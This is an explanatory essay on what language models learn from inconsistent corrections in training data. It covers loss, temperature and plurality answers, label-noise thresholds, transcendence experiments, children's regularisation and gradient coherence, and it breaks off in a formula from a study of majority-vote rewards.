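# What models learn from inconsistent corrections in their training data

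## What makes a correction inconsistent?

Any large collection of training examples contains mistakes. Many collections also contain corrections, such as a reply under a forum post, a tutor's remark in the margin, or a second attempt at the same solution. These corrections are rarely consistent. Two of them may contradict each other, many mistakes go uncorrected, and only some corrections appear in the same passage as the mistake.

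A common view is that models learn whatever is consistent across their training data and ignore whatever varies. If that is right, a model that sees the same mistake many times, corrected differently each time, will learn the mistake. To judge this view, we need to know something about how training works and define "inconsistent" more precisely than usual.

### How a model learns from examples

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens, or chunks of words. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models, it produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones before it. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

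Every training example supplies a target answer, the token or tokens that the model ought to have predicted. A formula called the loss measures how badly it did. For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) converts a loss of 2.3 to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165.

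For each parameter, the training program then calculates how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. In a gradient step, the program moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually adds up or averages the gradients for a batch of examples, so each step is a compromise among them. The procedure doesn't check whether a target is true, so if the target after "38 + 47 =" is the wrong answer 75, the step makes 75 more probable there.

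Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of general text. Finetuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set, often of instructions paired with target responses. Sebastian Raschka's *pretraining vs finetuning vs instruction finetuning* notes that many finetuning programs compute the loss only on the response tokens. The instruction is still part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to produce it. Because of this practice, called loss masking, a mistake can appear in the data without ever being a target.

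In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies a variety in which the model writes several answers to each question. The update then makes an answer more probable if it scored above its group's average and less probable if it scored below.

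In this literature, the teacher is the model or person that produces training data, and the student is the model that learns from it. Synthetic data is data written by a program or a model. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, counts anything that another AI model generated even in part as synthetic.

### The claim and its relatives

The claim that student models learn what is consistent and ignore what varies circulates as practical advice, with no obvious author. For example, Nakrani's *Synthetic Data*, a self-published book for practitioners, warns that a student will learn the error of a generator that is "reliably wrong the same way". This shows that the idea is in use, but it doesn't show that the idea is true.

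The closest research version comes from *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained models from scratch on math problems that came with both correct and incorrect solutions. He concludes that what the training left unfiltered was "consistent or learnable structure, not falsehood as such". His version is wider than the popular one because it includes "learnable" structure. Wrong answers can differ from problem to problem and still follow a rule a model can learn, and on his account such errors belong with the consistent ones. His subject is also slightly different, since his training data contains no text presented as a correction, only wrong solutions alongside right ones.

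Wilson and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. They argue that whether labels a model generates for itself can replace checked ones depends on "error coherence, not error rate", meaning whether the errors push the parameters in a shared direction. They say it was already known from older work that independent noise averages out, and that only their use of this idea to compare two sources of reward is new.

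*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), by a different group of researchers, supports the first half of the claim, about what students do learn. It describes finetuning datasets that carry incidental patterns alongside the intended ones, such as a link between a question's formatting and the content of its answer. Developers often overlook these patterns and models learn them, to the point of rejecting true facts presented in a particular question format. There is a counterpart in human learning. According to *Consistency Aware Robust Learning under Noisy Labels*, the brain learns more from small, consistent errors than from large, abrupt ones, although "error" there means the gap between what a person predicted and what happened, not a false statement in a textbook.

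None of this shows that the student ignores what varies, and the gradient step gives a reason to doubt it. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, a 2021 conference paper, points out that averaging gradients discards information about which patterns different parts of the data share. Ten examples with the same small gradient produce the same average as one example with a gradient ten times as large and nine with a gradient of zero. The paper proposes replacing the average with a rule modelled on the logical AND, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training already kept only what was consistent. Any advantage for consistent material must therefore come from how the gradients add up, and the size of that advantage is still an open question.

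### One slip, three kinds of inconsistency

Suppose a tutor keeps notes on a class that is learning to add, and a developer later trains a model on the notes. The exercise is 38 + 47, and the right answer is 85. Many pupils write 75 because they add 8 and 7, write down the 5 and forget to carry the 1.

In the first kind of inconsistency, every note corrects the same mistake, but the corrections disagree. The tutor, who is tired, changes 75 to 85 in one note, to 84 in another, and to 95 in a third after carrying 2 instead of 1. People who build synthetic data also encounter such conflicts. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), which describes a method for turning a teacher model's answers into training examples, drops every sample that has "conflicting answer corrections". This precaution is reasonable, but it works only if the developer can see the conflict, and a conflict between two notes far apart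 in a large dataset is easy to miss.

The second kind of inconsistency can arise even when all the corrections agree. The tutor writes 85 over the 75 in some notes but overlooks the slip in others. Any imperfect check on data will produce this pattern. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects measured properties of materials from published papers. Its checks stopped 402 of 816 candidate values, but an audit of 112 values that had passed, from three well-known papers, found that 30 were defective. A student trained on data checked this way sees some mistakes corrected or removed and others presented as fact.

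In the third kind, the mistake and its correction appear in the same text, as in "38 + 47 = 75. No, the 1 is missing: 85." Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu (2025) built pretraining data of this kind, called retry data, in which corrections immediately follow wrong solution steps. Token order matters here in a way that it does not in the other two kinds, because the model has just processed the mistake when it reaches the correction. Under plain next-token training, the model is trained to predict both.

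Real data mixes the three kinds freely, and the popular claim tends to be applied to all of them without saying which is meant. It best fits the first kind, where one fixed mistake appears with many stray corrections. Even there, its prediction depends on which part of the note the student has to produce. If the developer trains on the whole note, 75 is a target every time. If the pupil's work goes into the prompt and loss masking excludes it, the student never receives a gradient step towards writing 75, however often the number appears in the prompt. The claim in its usual form does not distinguish between these two set-ups.

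### Different answers and different words

Corrections can also vary in wording but give the same answer. The tutor might write "85, you forgot to carry", or "30 and 40 make 70, 8 and 7 make 15, so 85", or just "85!". The notes with 84 and 95 give different answers, even if the tutor otherwise worded them identically.

Varying the wording of a correction and varying its answer have opposite effects on training. Every rephrasing of a note that gives the answer 85 makes 85 more probable in a slightly different setting, so the answer is the one thing all the notes share. When the notes give different answers, each answer takes probability away from the others. Before concluding that the student will ignore corrections because they vary, one has to know whether the wording or the answer varies.

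A teacher model can be told to write corrections that differ in method or only in style. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the teacher writes several corrections for one student error. If the student's wrong answers varied widely, the teacher has to solve the problem by different methods, such as algebra, step-by-step arithmetic or working backwards. If the error was an occasional slip, the teacher keeps as much of the student's work as it can, and the corrections differ "only in their local correction style". In both cases, the corrections are meant to reach the same final answer.

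Differences in method or explanation fall somewhere between differences in content and differences in wording. A pupil who answers 75 to 47 + 38 may have forgotten to carry, or may have misread 47 as 37. One correction may therefore say "you forgot to carry" and the next "you copied the number wrongly", though both give the answer as 85. A student could learn the answer from these corrections without settling on what went wrong. Whether a set of corrections is consistent therefore depends on which part of them one compares.

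### Random and systematic error

A similar distinction applies to the mistakes themselves, which can be systematic or random. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building text-processing systems, describes systematic errors as sharing a common cause and random errors as differing from one another, with no single cause. For training data, it is useful to define a random error as a wrong answer that is independent of the errors in other examples, and a systematic error as one that comes from a rule or habit that many examples share.

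Forgetting the carry is a systematic error. It turns 38 + 47 into 75, 56 + 27 into 73 and 29 + 45 into 64. As strings of digits, these wrong answers have nothing special in common, but a single habit produces them all, so Krestnikov's "learnable" is a better test than repetition. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) uses a cruder case, a simulated learner who applies the procedure for addition to multiplication and would presumably get 7 for 3 × 4. A pupil who writes 58 because their pen slips has made a random error. A tutor's stray corrections to 84 and 95 are likewise random if they come from tiredness, and systematic if they come from a bad habit.

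Researchers who study wrong labels by inserting them on purpose use two standard types of noise. Under symmetric label noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong options. Under pairwise noise, it is always the same one. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) calls the second type confusable-pair noise and describes it as the harder case, "because the corrupted rows agree with each other". Pairwise noise counts as systematic because the wrong label is fixed, even though chance still decides which examples receive it.

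Errors in synthetic data also tend to be systematic, if a rule of thumb that Lambert reports is right. It says that preference data from people (judgements about which of two answers is better) has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. He presents this as a colloquial saying, not a measurement, but the way Khan and Misri built their dataset shows how it could happen. One model wrote each message to fit an intended answer, a second pass guessed the answer without seeing it, and a row was kept only if the two matched. This check should reduce random errors, but they note that it cannot remove an error that both passes share.

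### What would count for the claim, and what against

Suppose 100 notes each give one answer to 38 + 47. In 40 of them, the mistaken answer 75 is left uncorrected. The other 60 give six different answers, ten notes each, and one of the six is 85. A student that only reproduced these frequencies would put a probability of 0.4 on 75 and 0.1 on each of the others. If it had to give its single most probable answer, it would output 75. That output would not show that the student had learned the mistake and ignored the corrections, because 0.6 of its probability would still be on the other six answers. There would be evidence for that claim only if the student gave 75 a probability clearly above 0.4.

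Krestnikov's work turns on the same trap, seen from the other side. The usual test compares the right answer with one wrong answer, and where the wrong answers are many, the right one wins simply because its rivals split their share. He therefore measures the right answer against all the wrong ones together:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

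In his main corpora, each problem appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so a student that only copies frequencies scores exactly 0.5. After running this and other controls, he withdrew three claims from the first version of his own paper. Those withdrawals are a reason for some caution about studies that report only which answer won.

Transfer would also support the claim. If the student trained on notes about 38 + 47 and similar sums answers 73 to a new exercise, 56 + 27, it has learned the habit and not just a number. Writing 75 after "the pupil's answer was" would be much weaker evidence, because that accurately describes the notes.

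The claim would be weaker if the student answered 85 even though 75 was far more common in the notes, but the interpretation would depend on what the student knew beforehand. A pretrained model that can already add brings what it learned in pretraining about 38 + 47 into finetuning, so its resistance to the notes may not be good evidence of how it learns something new. Models trained from scratch give a cleaner test, but they are small and unlike the models people use.

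Whether the student ignores the inconsistent correction needs a separate test. A researcher can give the student the opening of the note in which the tutor wrote 84, including the pupil's name and the date, and see whether it completes the note with 84. If it does so far more often than it would for a note it has never seen, it has stored a correction that agreed with nothing else in the data. It could still answer 75, or 85, to everybody who simply asks for the sum.

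## What does a model answer when its corrections disagree?

Start with one prompt, "38 + 47 =", and suppose that the answer is always a single token. The training data contains this prompt many times, with different answers. Let $q_k$ be the share of the examples that give answer $k$, and $p_k$ the probability the model assigns to it. Averaged over the examples, the cross-entropy loss (also called log loss) is

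$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

The model calculates a score $z_k$ for each possible answer, exponentiates the scores, and divides by their total to get probabilities. With a little calculus, the slope of the loss for each score comes out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

If 40% of the notes give 75 as the answer and the model gives 75 a probability of 0.3, the slope is −0.1, and a gradient step raises the score for 75. At a probability of 0.5, the slope is +0.1 and the step lowers the score. The slopes are all zero only when the model's probability for every answer matches that answer's share of the notes ($p_k = q_k$), and the loss is then at its minimum. A fully trained model therefore reproduces the proportions in its data.

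In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply the same result to data from several experts. If each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, the model with the lowest loss outputs the average of the experts' probabilities.

This idealisation assumes that the model can fit every prompt separately and that training continues until it brings no further improvement. After a short finetuning run, the model's probabilities are somewhere between their old values and the proportions in the new data. Real models also use the same parameters for many prompts, so what they learn first depends partly on gradient coherence, the degree to which examples produce similar parameter changes.

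### One repeated answer against twelve scattered ones

A model with these probabilities still needs a rule for choosing what to output. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option. If the model's probabilities match its training data, that is the answer that appears most often, even if fewer than half of the examples give it.

In case A, a version of the earlier example with more widely scattered corrections, 40 of 100 notes repeat the error 75, and the other 60 give twelve different corrections, with five notes for each. Greedy decoding still returns 75, even if one of the twelve corrections is the right answer, 85. In case B, 60 of 100 notes give twelve different errors, with five notes for each, and the other 40 give the correction 85. Greedy decoding returns 85, although most of the notes are wrong.

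The alternative to greedy decoding is to sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier answers:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are, so in case A the model answers 75 in 40% of draws. At temperature 0.5 each probability is squared before the division:

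$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 12 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.19} \approx 0.84$$

| Temperature | How often the 40-note answer appears | How often each five-note answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

At temperature 1, the case A model makes the mistake less than half the time. At temperature 0.25, the same model almost always makes it, and someone who saw only those samples might conclude that the corrections had no effect. In case B, the same change of temperature raises the share of right answers from 40% to 99.7%.

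### How much error the plurality can survive

Now suppose a question has $K$ possible answers, one of them right, and a fraction $\eta$ of the examples give a wrong one. If the errors spread evenly over the wrong options (symmetric noise), each wrong answer has a share of $\eta/(K-1)$. The right answer is the plurality as long as

$$1 - \eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1}, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

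With ten options, the right answer wins until 90% of the examples are wrong. Case B has thirteen options, so its limit is about 92%, far above its error rate of 60%.

If all the errors fall on one option (pairwise noise), the condition is $1 - \eta > \eta$, so the right answer stops being more common than the wrong one once half the examples are wrong, however many options there are. With only two options, the two limits are the same, since there is only one way to be wrong.

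Most data falls between these extremes. If the most common wrong answer accounts for a fraction $s$ of all the errors, the right answer wins while

$$\eta < \frac{1}{1+s}$$

Setting $s$ to $1/(K-1)$ or to 1 gives the two limits above. Suppose the right answer, 85, is one of the twelve corrections in case A. Then 95 of the 100 notes are wrong and 40 of those 95 agree on 75, so $s$ is about 0.42 and the limit is about 70%. The right answer has only five notes and would need more than 40 to beat 75.

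For a developer, the size of the largest group of matching errors is therefore at least as important as the overall error rate. The formulas also assume that each question appears often enough for the share of each answer to settle near its expected value. If a question appears only once, its plurality answer is the one in that example, so at an error rate of 60% the model will be wrong 60% of the time unless it can draw on similar questions. Experiments are needed to measure how much noise real networks tolerate.

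### Same answer, different words

So far each answer has been a single token. In a longer reply, which the model writes token by token, the result depends on where the notes start to differ.

Suppose 40 corrections are just "75", and 60 give the answer 85 in twelve different wordings, with five corrections per wording. If every correction starts with the answer, as in "85, you forgot to carry" or "85!", all 60 add to the probability of 85 as the first token. Greedy decoding therefore selects 85, since the wordings differ only after that token.

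If the notes that say 85 start with an explanation, and each of the twelve wordings has a different first token, each opening has a probability of 0.05, against 0.4 for 75. Greedy decoding then writes 75, even though 60% of the notes say 85. Lowering the temperature also favors 75. Sampling the first token at temperature 0.5 gives 75 in 84% of replies, compared with 40% at temperature 1. One remedy is to sample many complete replies at temperature 1 and count only their final answers, about 60% of which would be 85.

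Real explanations often share their opening words. If nine of the twelve wordings began with "You", that token would have a probability of 0.45, and greedy decoding would choose it and then reach 85.

When several answers start with the same token, a model can also give an answer that hardly any notes gave. Some tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers into single digits. Suppose the twelve corrections in case A are the ten numbers from 80 to 89, plus 65 and 95. Fifty notes then start with 8 and only 40 with 7. Greedy decoding writes 8, picks one of ten equally common second digits, and produces a number that only five notes gave. The plurality rule is exact only when each competing answer has a different token at the point where they diverge.

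### Chess players and their blunders

A model trained on weak experts could do better than any of them if greedy decoding returns the plurality answer and the experts make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and tested it on chess.

The researchers trained models with 50 million parameters, small by today's standards, on chess games from the website Lichess. They capped the players' ratings in each model's training games at 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Glicko-2 scale of playing strength. The models received the moves and results as plain text, without player ratings, rules or a picture of the board. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels.

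At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, such gains require low temperature. A model that samples from the average of its experts gets the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best score in the group. Low temperature can help even with one expert, if that expert plays the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. If it picks at random with probability $\rho$, a random pick is still right one time in $K$, so its error rate is $\rho(K-1)/K$, which is below the threshold above for any $\rho$ less than 1.

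To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate positions from 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40% on average. The gains were skewed, with some positions improving by more than five percentage points. One would expect this if players mostly choose reasonable moves and blunder in different ways at critical moments.

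The comparison with a vote is loose, because chess games diverge so quickly that most middle-game positions occur only once in the data. The model therefore has to combine evidence from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues support this with a plot of the model's internal representations, in which related positions lie close together. The plot is suggestive, but it is much less direct evidence than counting answers to one question. They also fed the games to the model one character at a time, so all knight moves share a first character and pool their probability, just as the numbers in the eighties did.

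The researchers hypothesize that the model that failed did so because its training data lacked diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' moves were less varied in the datasets with higher rating caps. But this could be because stronger players share the same mistakes, or because they agree on good moves and leave less to correct, and the measure can't distinguish between the two.

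### Experts who each know a fifth of the facts

In the chess data, nobody controlled how often the players erred or whether their errors matched. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built a dataset in which they could set the error rate and generate the errors independently. They took a network of facts with a realistic structure and replaced the names with invented ones, so that a pretrained model couldn't already know the answers. They gave each simulated expert its own copy of the network, in which each fact was correct with a probability called coverage. Otherwise, they swapped one of the fact's two entities for a random one of the same type, such as another person or country.

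The researchers wrote the experts' facts as sentences of the form "The [relation] of [entity] is ..." and finetuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs of them. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

The threshold formula shows why this is possible. Coverage of 20% means an error rate of 80%, and if the errors are evenly spread, the right answer is still the most common one when there are more than five options. For a given fact, about 20 of the 100 experts are right, while the other 80 give many different wrong names. The number of experts also matters, because with only three, it's possible that no two will agree.

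The result depends on the experts making their errors independently. When 80% of the experts are wrong, the right answer loses if any single wrong answer accounts for more than a quarter of the errors. For example, if 30 of the 80 mistaken experts in a group of 100 had taken their answer from the same faulty textbook, that answer would beat the correct one by 30 to 20. Adding more experts in the same proportions would make the wrong result more certain.

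Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. They describe another way for a model to outperform its sources, which they call skill selection. It works if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. The correct answer can then be the most common one in the data even if most experts would get it wrong when asked.

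In their simulation, an expert who is right about a topic with probability $s$ writes down each fact on it with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, experts with no knowledge of a topic write nothing about it, and at $\alpha = 0$ everyone writes about everything. Suppose five experts know a topic perfectly and 95 share one misconception about it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the 95 produce about 19 wrong statements for every five right ones from the other experts. Right statements outnumber wrong ones only once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.95.

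Abreu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1, with experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$ and came close to perfect when there were enough experts. As they describe the set-up, however, the wrong facts again came from random swaps, and they didn't plant the same misconception in several experts. The experiment shows that selective writing helps, but doesn't directly test whether it can overcome an error that several experts share.

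Skill selection, unlike low temperature, changes the proportions in the data, so it can help even when the model samples at temperature 1. The proof that an average can't beat the best expert doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that all experts are equally likely to answer every question.

### Children regularise, adults match

People also learn from inconsistent sources, and psychologists have studied how closely they reproduce the mix of forms they hear. Some learners use each form about as often as they heard it, which is called probability matching and resembles sampling at temperature 1. Others use one form nearly all the time, which is called regularisation and is more like greedy decoding.

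The best-known case is Simon, a deaf boy described in *When learners surpass their models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004). He learned American Sign Language from his parents, who had started learning it in their late teens and used parts of its grammar inconsistently. Simon's own signing was far more regular than theirs. According to *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2022), the parents of such children usually produce one form more often than any other in a given context, and that form is usually, but not always, correct. A child who picks the most frequent form will therefore correct most of the parents' errors, but will always use the wrong form in the few contexts where it is the most frequent.

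Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, studied this question by teaching adults invented languages in which a short word like "the" followed some nouns but not others, with no pattern. The adults heard the word after 45%, 60%, 75% or all of the nouns, and they used it at about the rate they had heard. Of the 37 adults who completed the speaking test, 31 did not follow an all-or-nothing rule.

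A second experiment included children aged five to seven. Of the seven who heard the word after 60% of the nouns in sentences, five followed a consistent rule. One always used the word, and four always left it out. Leaving it out was less common in the sentences but more common overall, because the researchers had also taught the nouns on their own, without the word. Counting both, only 35% of the nouns had it. The groups were very small, and the difference between children and adults was statistically significant only when the researchers compared the children with the adults from the first experiment.

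Austin and colleagues later ran a version that closely resembles case A. One form appeared after 40% of the nouns, a second after 20%, and ten others after 4% each.

| Learners | Number | Use of the 40% form |
|---|---|---|
| Children of about 5 to 6 | 11 | 81.1% |
| Children of about 7 to 8 | 9 | 49.5% |
| Adults | 8 | 44.5% |

At a temperature of about 0.42, a model that had matched these proportions would produce the top form 81% of the time, the second form about 16%, and the ten rare forms about 3% in total. The young children used the second form only 5.5% of the time and the rare forms 13.4%. Lowering the temperature would therefore reproduce their preference for the most common form, but not their use of the others.

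Later work has found a less clear contrast between children and adults. Chen and Schuler (2022) note that children don't always regularise variation in the language they hear. Adults sometimes do, as Hudson Kam and Newport found in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), but only when the inconsistencies are most complex. A common explanation for why children regularise is that they have less memory for the rarer forms, but *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, a review of the field, describes this as unlikely to be the main cause. Mandelshtam and Komarova revisited the data on Simon and developed a learning algorithm that can become more consistent than its source without any built-in preference for particular patterns.

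Children also stop regularising when something predicts the variation. In another experiment by Austin and colleagues, two languages each had one form that appeared 67% of the time and another that appeared 33%. In the language where the choice was random, children of five and six used the common form 85.8% of the time. In the language where each noun always took the same form, they used the common form 67.3% of the time and mostly put each form with the right nouns.

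The same holds for a language model, because it learns how often each answer follows a particular prompt. If a tutor always writes 75 in one pupil's notes and 85 in another's, the answers conflict only when the prompt leaves out the pupil's name.

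## Why do examples that agree outweigh examples that do not?

The plurality rule applies only to questions that appear many times, and most questions in a training set appear only once. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so a training step that changes its answer to one sum also changes its answers to others. Correct notes about other sums can therefore outweigh a mistake in one note, and other notes with the same mistake can reinforce it.

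### Gradients that add up

An influential account of this effect comes from Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*. He wanted to explain why neural networks find general patterns in real data when they have enough parameters to memorise random labels. His hypothesis has four steps:

1. Similar examples produce similar gradients, and dissimilar examples produce dissimilar ones.
2. The overall gradient is the sum of the gradients for each example, so it is stronger in directions where they reinforce each other.
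3. Parameters move in proportion to the gradient, so they change faster in those directions.
4. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once over changes that help only one or a few.

Chatterjee illustrates this with two training examples, *a* and *b*. The network can improve on each of them in two equally good ways, one of which is the same for both. The sum of their gradients is then

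$$g = g_{a_1} + 2g_{ab} + g_{b_1}$$

The shared direction $g_{ab}$ counts twice, and the two private directions count once each. For notes on 38 + 47 and 56 + 27, moving in the private directions might store each sum, while moving in the shared direction might teach the model to carry. If both notes contain the carrying mistake, moving in the shared direction teaches the model that mistake, and the direction still counts twice.

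Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, describe a small model that multiplies each of six inputs by its own weight and adds the results. All the weights start at zero. Each of the four training examples uses one input that no other example uses, and all four also use the sixth input. In the average gradient, the shared weight's component is four times as large as each private weight's, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. The model fits an example once its private weight and the shared weight add up to 1, which happens when the private weight is 0.2 and the shared weight is 0.8. On a new example that has only the shared input in common with the others, the model outputs 80% of the right answer. Without the shared input, it would fit the four training examples just as well but output zero for the new one.

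The private weights are small but not zero, so what varies between examples still affects the model. With $m$ examples instead of four, the shared weight would end at $m/(m+1)$, and the private weights would shrink as $m$ grew but never reach zero. Chatterjee and Zielinski eliminate them by replacing the average gradient with the median for each weight, which is zero for any input that only one of the four examples uses.

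### Clean and corrupted digits

Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. He randomly chose 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images and shuffled the labels among them. A shuffled label is sometimes right by chance, so about 77.5% of the labels are still correct when 25% are shuffled.

The hypothesis predicts that noise slows learning. A small gradient step lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the squared length of the overall gradient. If $m$ examples have gradients of equal length, the squared length of their sum is $m$ times that of a single gradient when the gradients are unrelated, and $m^2$ times when they are identical.

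All the networks eventually fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They took longer when there was more noise, and within each noisy dataset they learned the intact labels faster than the shuffled ones. At noise levels of 25% and 50%, the examples with intact labels accounted for most of the early fall in the loss. Once the networks had fitted these examples, their gradients shrank and the gradients from the shuffled examples dominated, which helps explain why stopping training early can protect a model from bad labels.

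The evidence at 75% noise is weaker. The corrupted examples were so numerous that together they contributed more than the intact ones from the start. Chatterjee then compared the average contribution per example over the first ten steps, and described the difference as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". He measured only a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights.

In a second experiment, Chatterjee changed the training procedure. For each parameter, he clipped the most extreme gradients in every batch of 100 examples, so that no single example could move the parameter very far. When he clipped two or more values at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were correct, as one would expect if the network had learned the correct labels and few of the wrong ones. With heavy clipping, however, accuracy peaked and then fell.

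Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020) ran similar experiments with larger image-recognition networks in *Explaining Memorization and Generalization*, some of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their results agreed with those on MNIST, and suppressing updates that few examples supported again reduced overfitting. According to *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025), suppressing these updates worked even when many of the labels were wrong.

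Corrupted examples might also differ from clean ones in the size of their gradients. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) separates the effect of size from the effect of agreement. It studies training with steps so large that the process is barely stable, which gives some groups of examples an advantage. One experiment displaced a group of outlying examples by the same distance as before, but in random directions. The group's advantage collapsed, although size alone would predict no change.

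### Agreement where there is nothing to learn

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure gradient coherence as the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps when the model takes a small step along that example's gradient. This number is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and $m$ if all $m$ of them are identical. In the six-input model it is 2.5, because each example helps itself fully and the other three by half.

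They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet and measured coherence on a sample of 50,000 images. Coherence started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes through the data, and returned to about 1 by the end of training. It was much lower when they replaced the images with random noise, as the hypothesis predicts.

*Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2020) reported that coherence reached the hundreds during training on real images with random labels. It should have stayed near 1, because one example's random label carries no information about another's. Networks apparently find shared patterns even when those patterns can't help with new data.

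AlexNet, an older image network, behaved similarly on images of pure noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that its coherence became surprisingly high late in training, though still lower than on real images. Measured separately, the first few layers had coherence close to 1 on noise and much higher on real images, while the layers nearer the output had similar coherence on both. The researchers conclude that an average over the whole network is too coarse a measure.

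One plausible explanation is that the similarity between examples depends on the state of the network. Chatterjee's first paper notes that two examples count as similar only if the current parameters treat them alike, and that this changes during training. Once a network has started to group images by their random labels, some updates may help a whole group.

Errors in training data can be independent when they enter a dataset and still come to share a gradient direction later. High coherence also doesn't prove that a model is learning something true or useful. Chatterjee and Zielinski proved a bound on the gap between training and test performance that tightens as coherence rises, but they describe it as extremely loose and useful only as a qualitative guide.

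### A batch of 256 questions

Wilson and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each maths question. A correct reward, which they call the gold reward, is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A majority-vote reward is 1 if the final answer matches the most common answer among the 16, even if that answer has less than half the votes. The majority-vote reward needs no reference answer, but it rewards a mistake whenever the most common answer is wrong.

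They start from a general fact about adding vectors. Suppose a batch has $B$ questions whose gradients have a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$. Alignment works like a cosine, so it is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The length of their sum is then

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\Big\| = s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

If each gradient in a batch of $B$ questions has length $s$, unrelated gradients add up to a length of $s\sqrt{B}$ because they partly cancel, and identical ones add up to $sB$. In a batch of 256, that is $16s$ against $256s$. Real gradients are much closer to unrelated than to identical. For one model, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and the rewards were correct. At an alignment of $\rho = 0.02$, the sum has a length of about $40s$, two and a half times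 the length for unrelated gradients. The shared part of the sum becomes larger than the rest at roughly $1/\rho$ questions, or about 50 at this alignment.

A question's own label has very little influence on what the model learns about that question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The first training batch had 76 usable questions with a wrong majority answer. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch pushed the model toward those answers.

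### Shrinkage and misdirection

A wrong label can weaken an update or turn it. To separate the two effects, Wilson and colleagues write the majority-vote update as

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage, $\beta$, is the fraction of the correct update that is missing. The misdirection, $R$, is the length of $E_\perp$, the part of the update perpendicular to the correct one, divided by the length of the correct update. More training can make up for shrinkage, which acts much like a lower learning rate, but misdirection moves the model towards something else.

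Their Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

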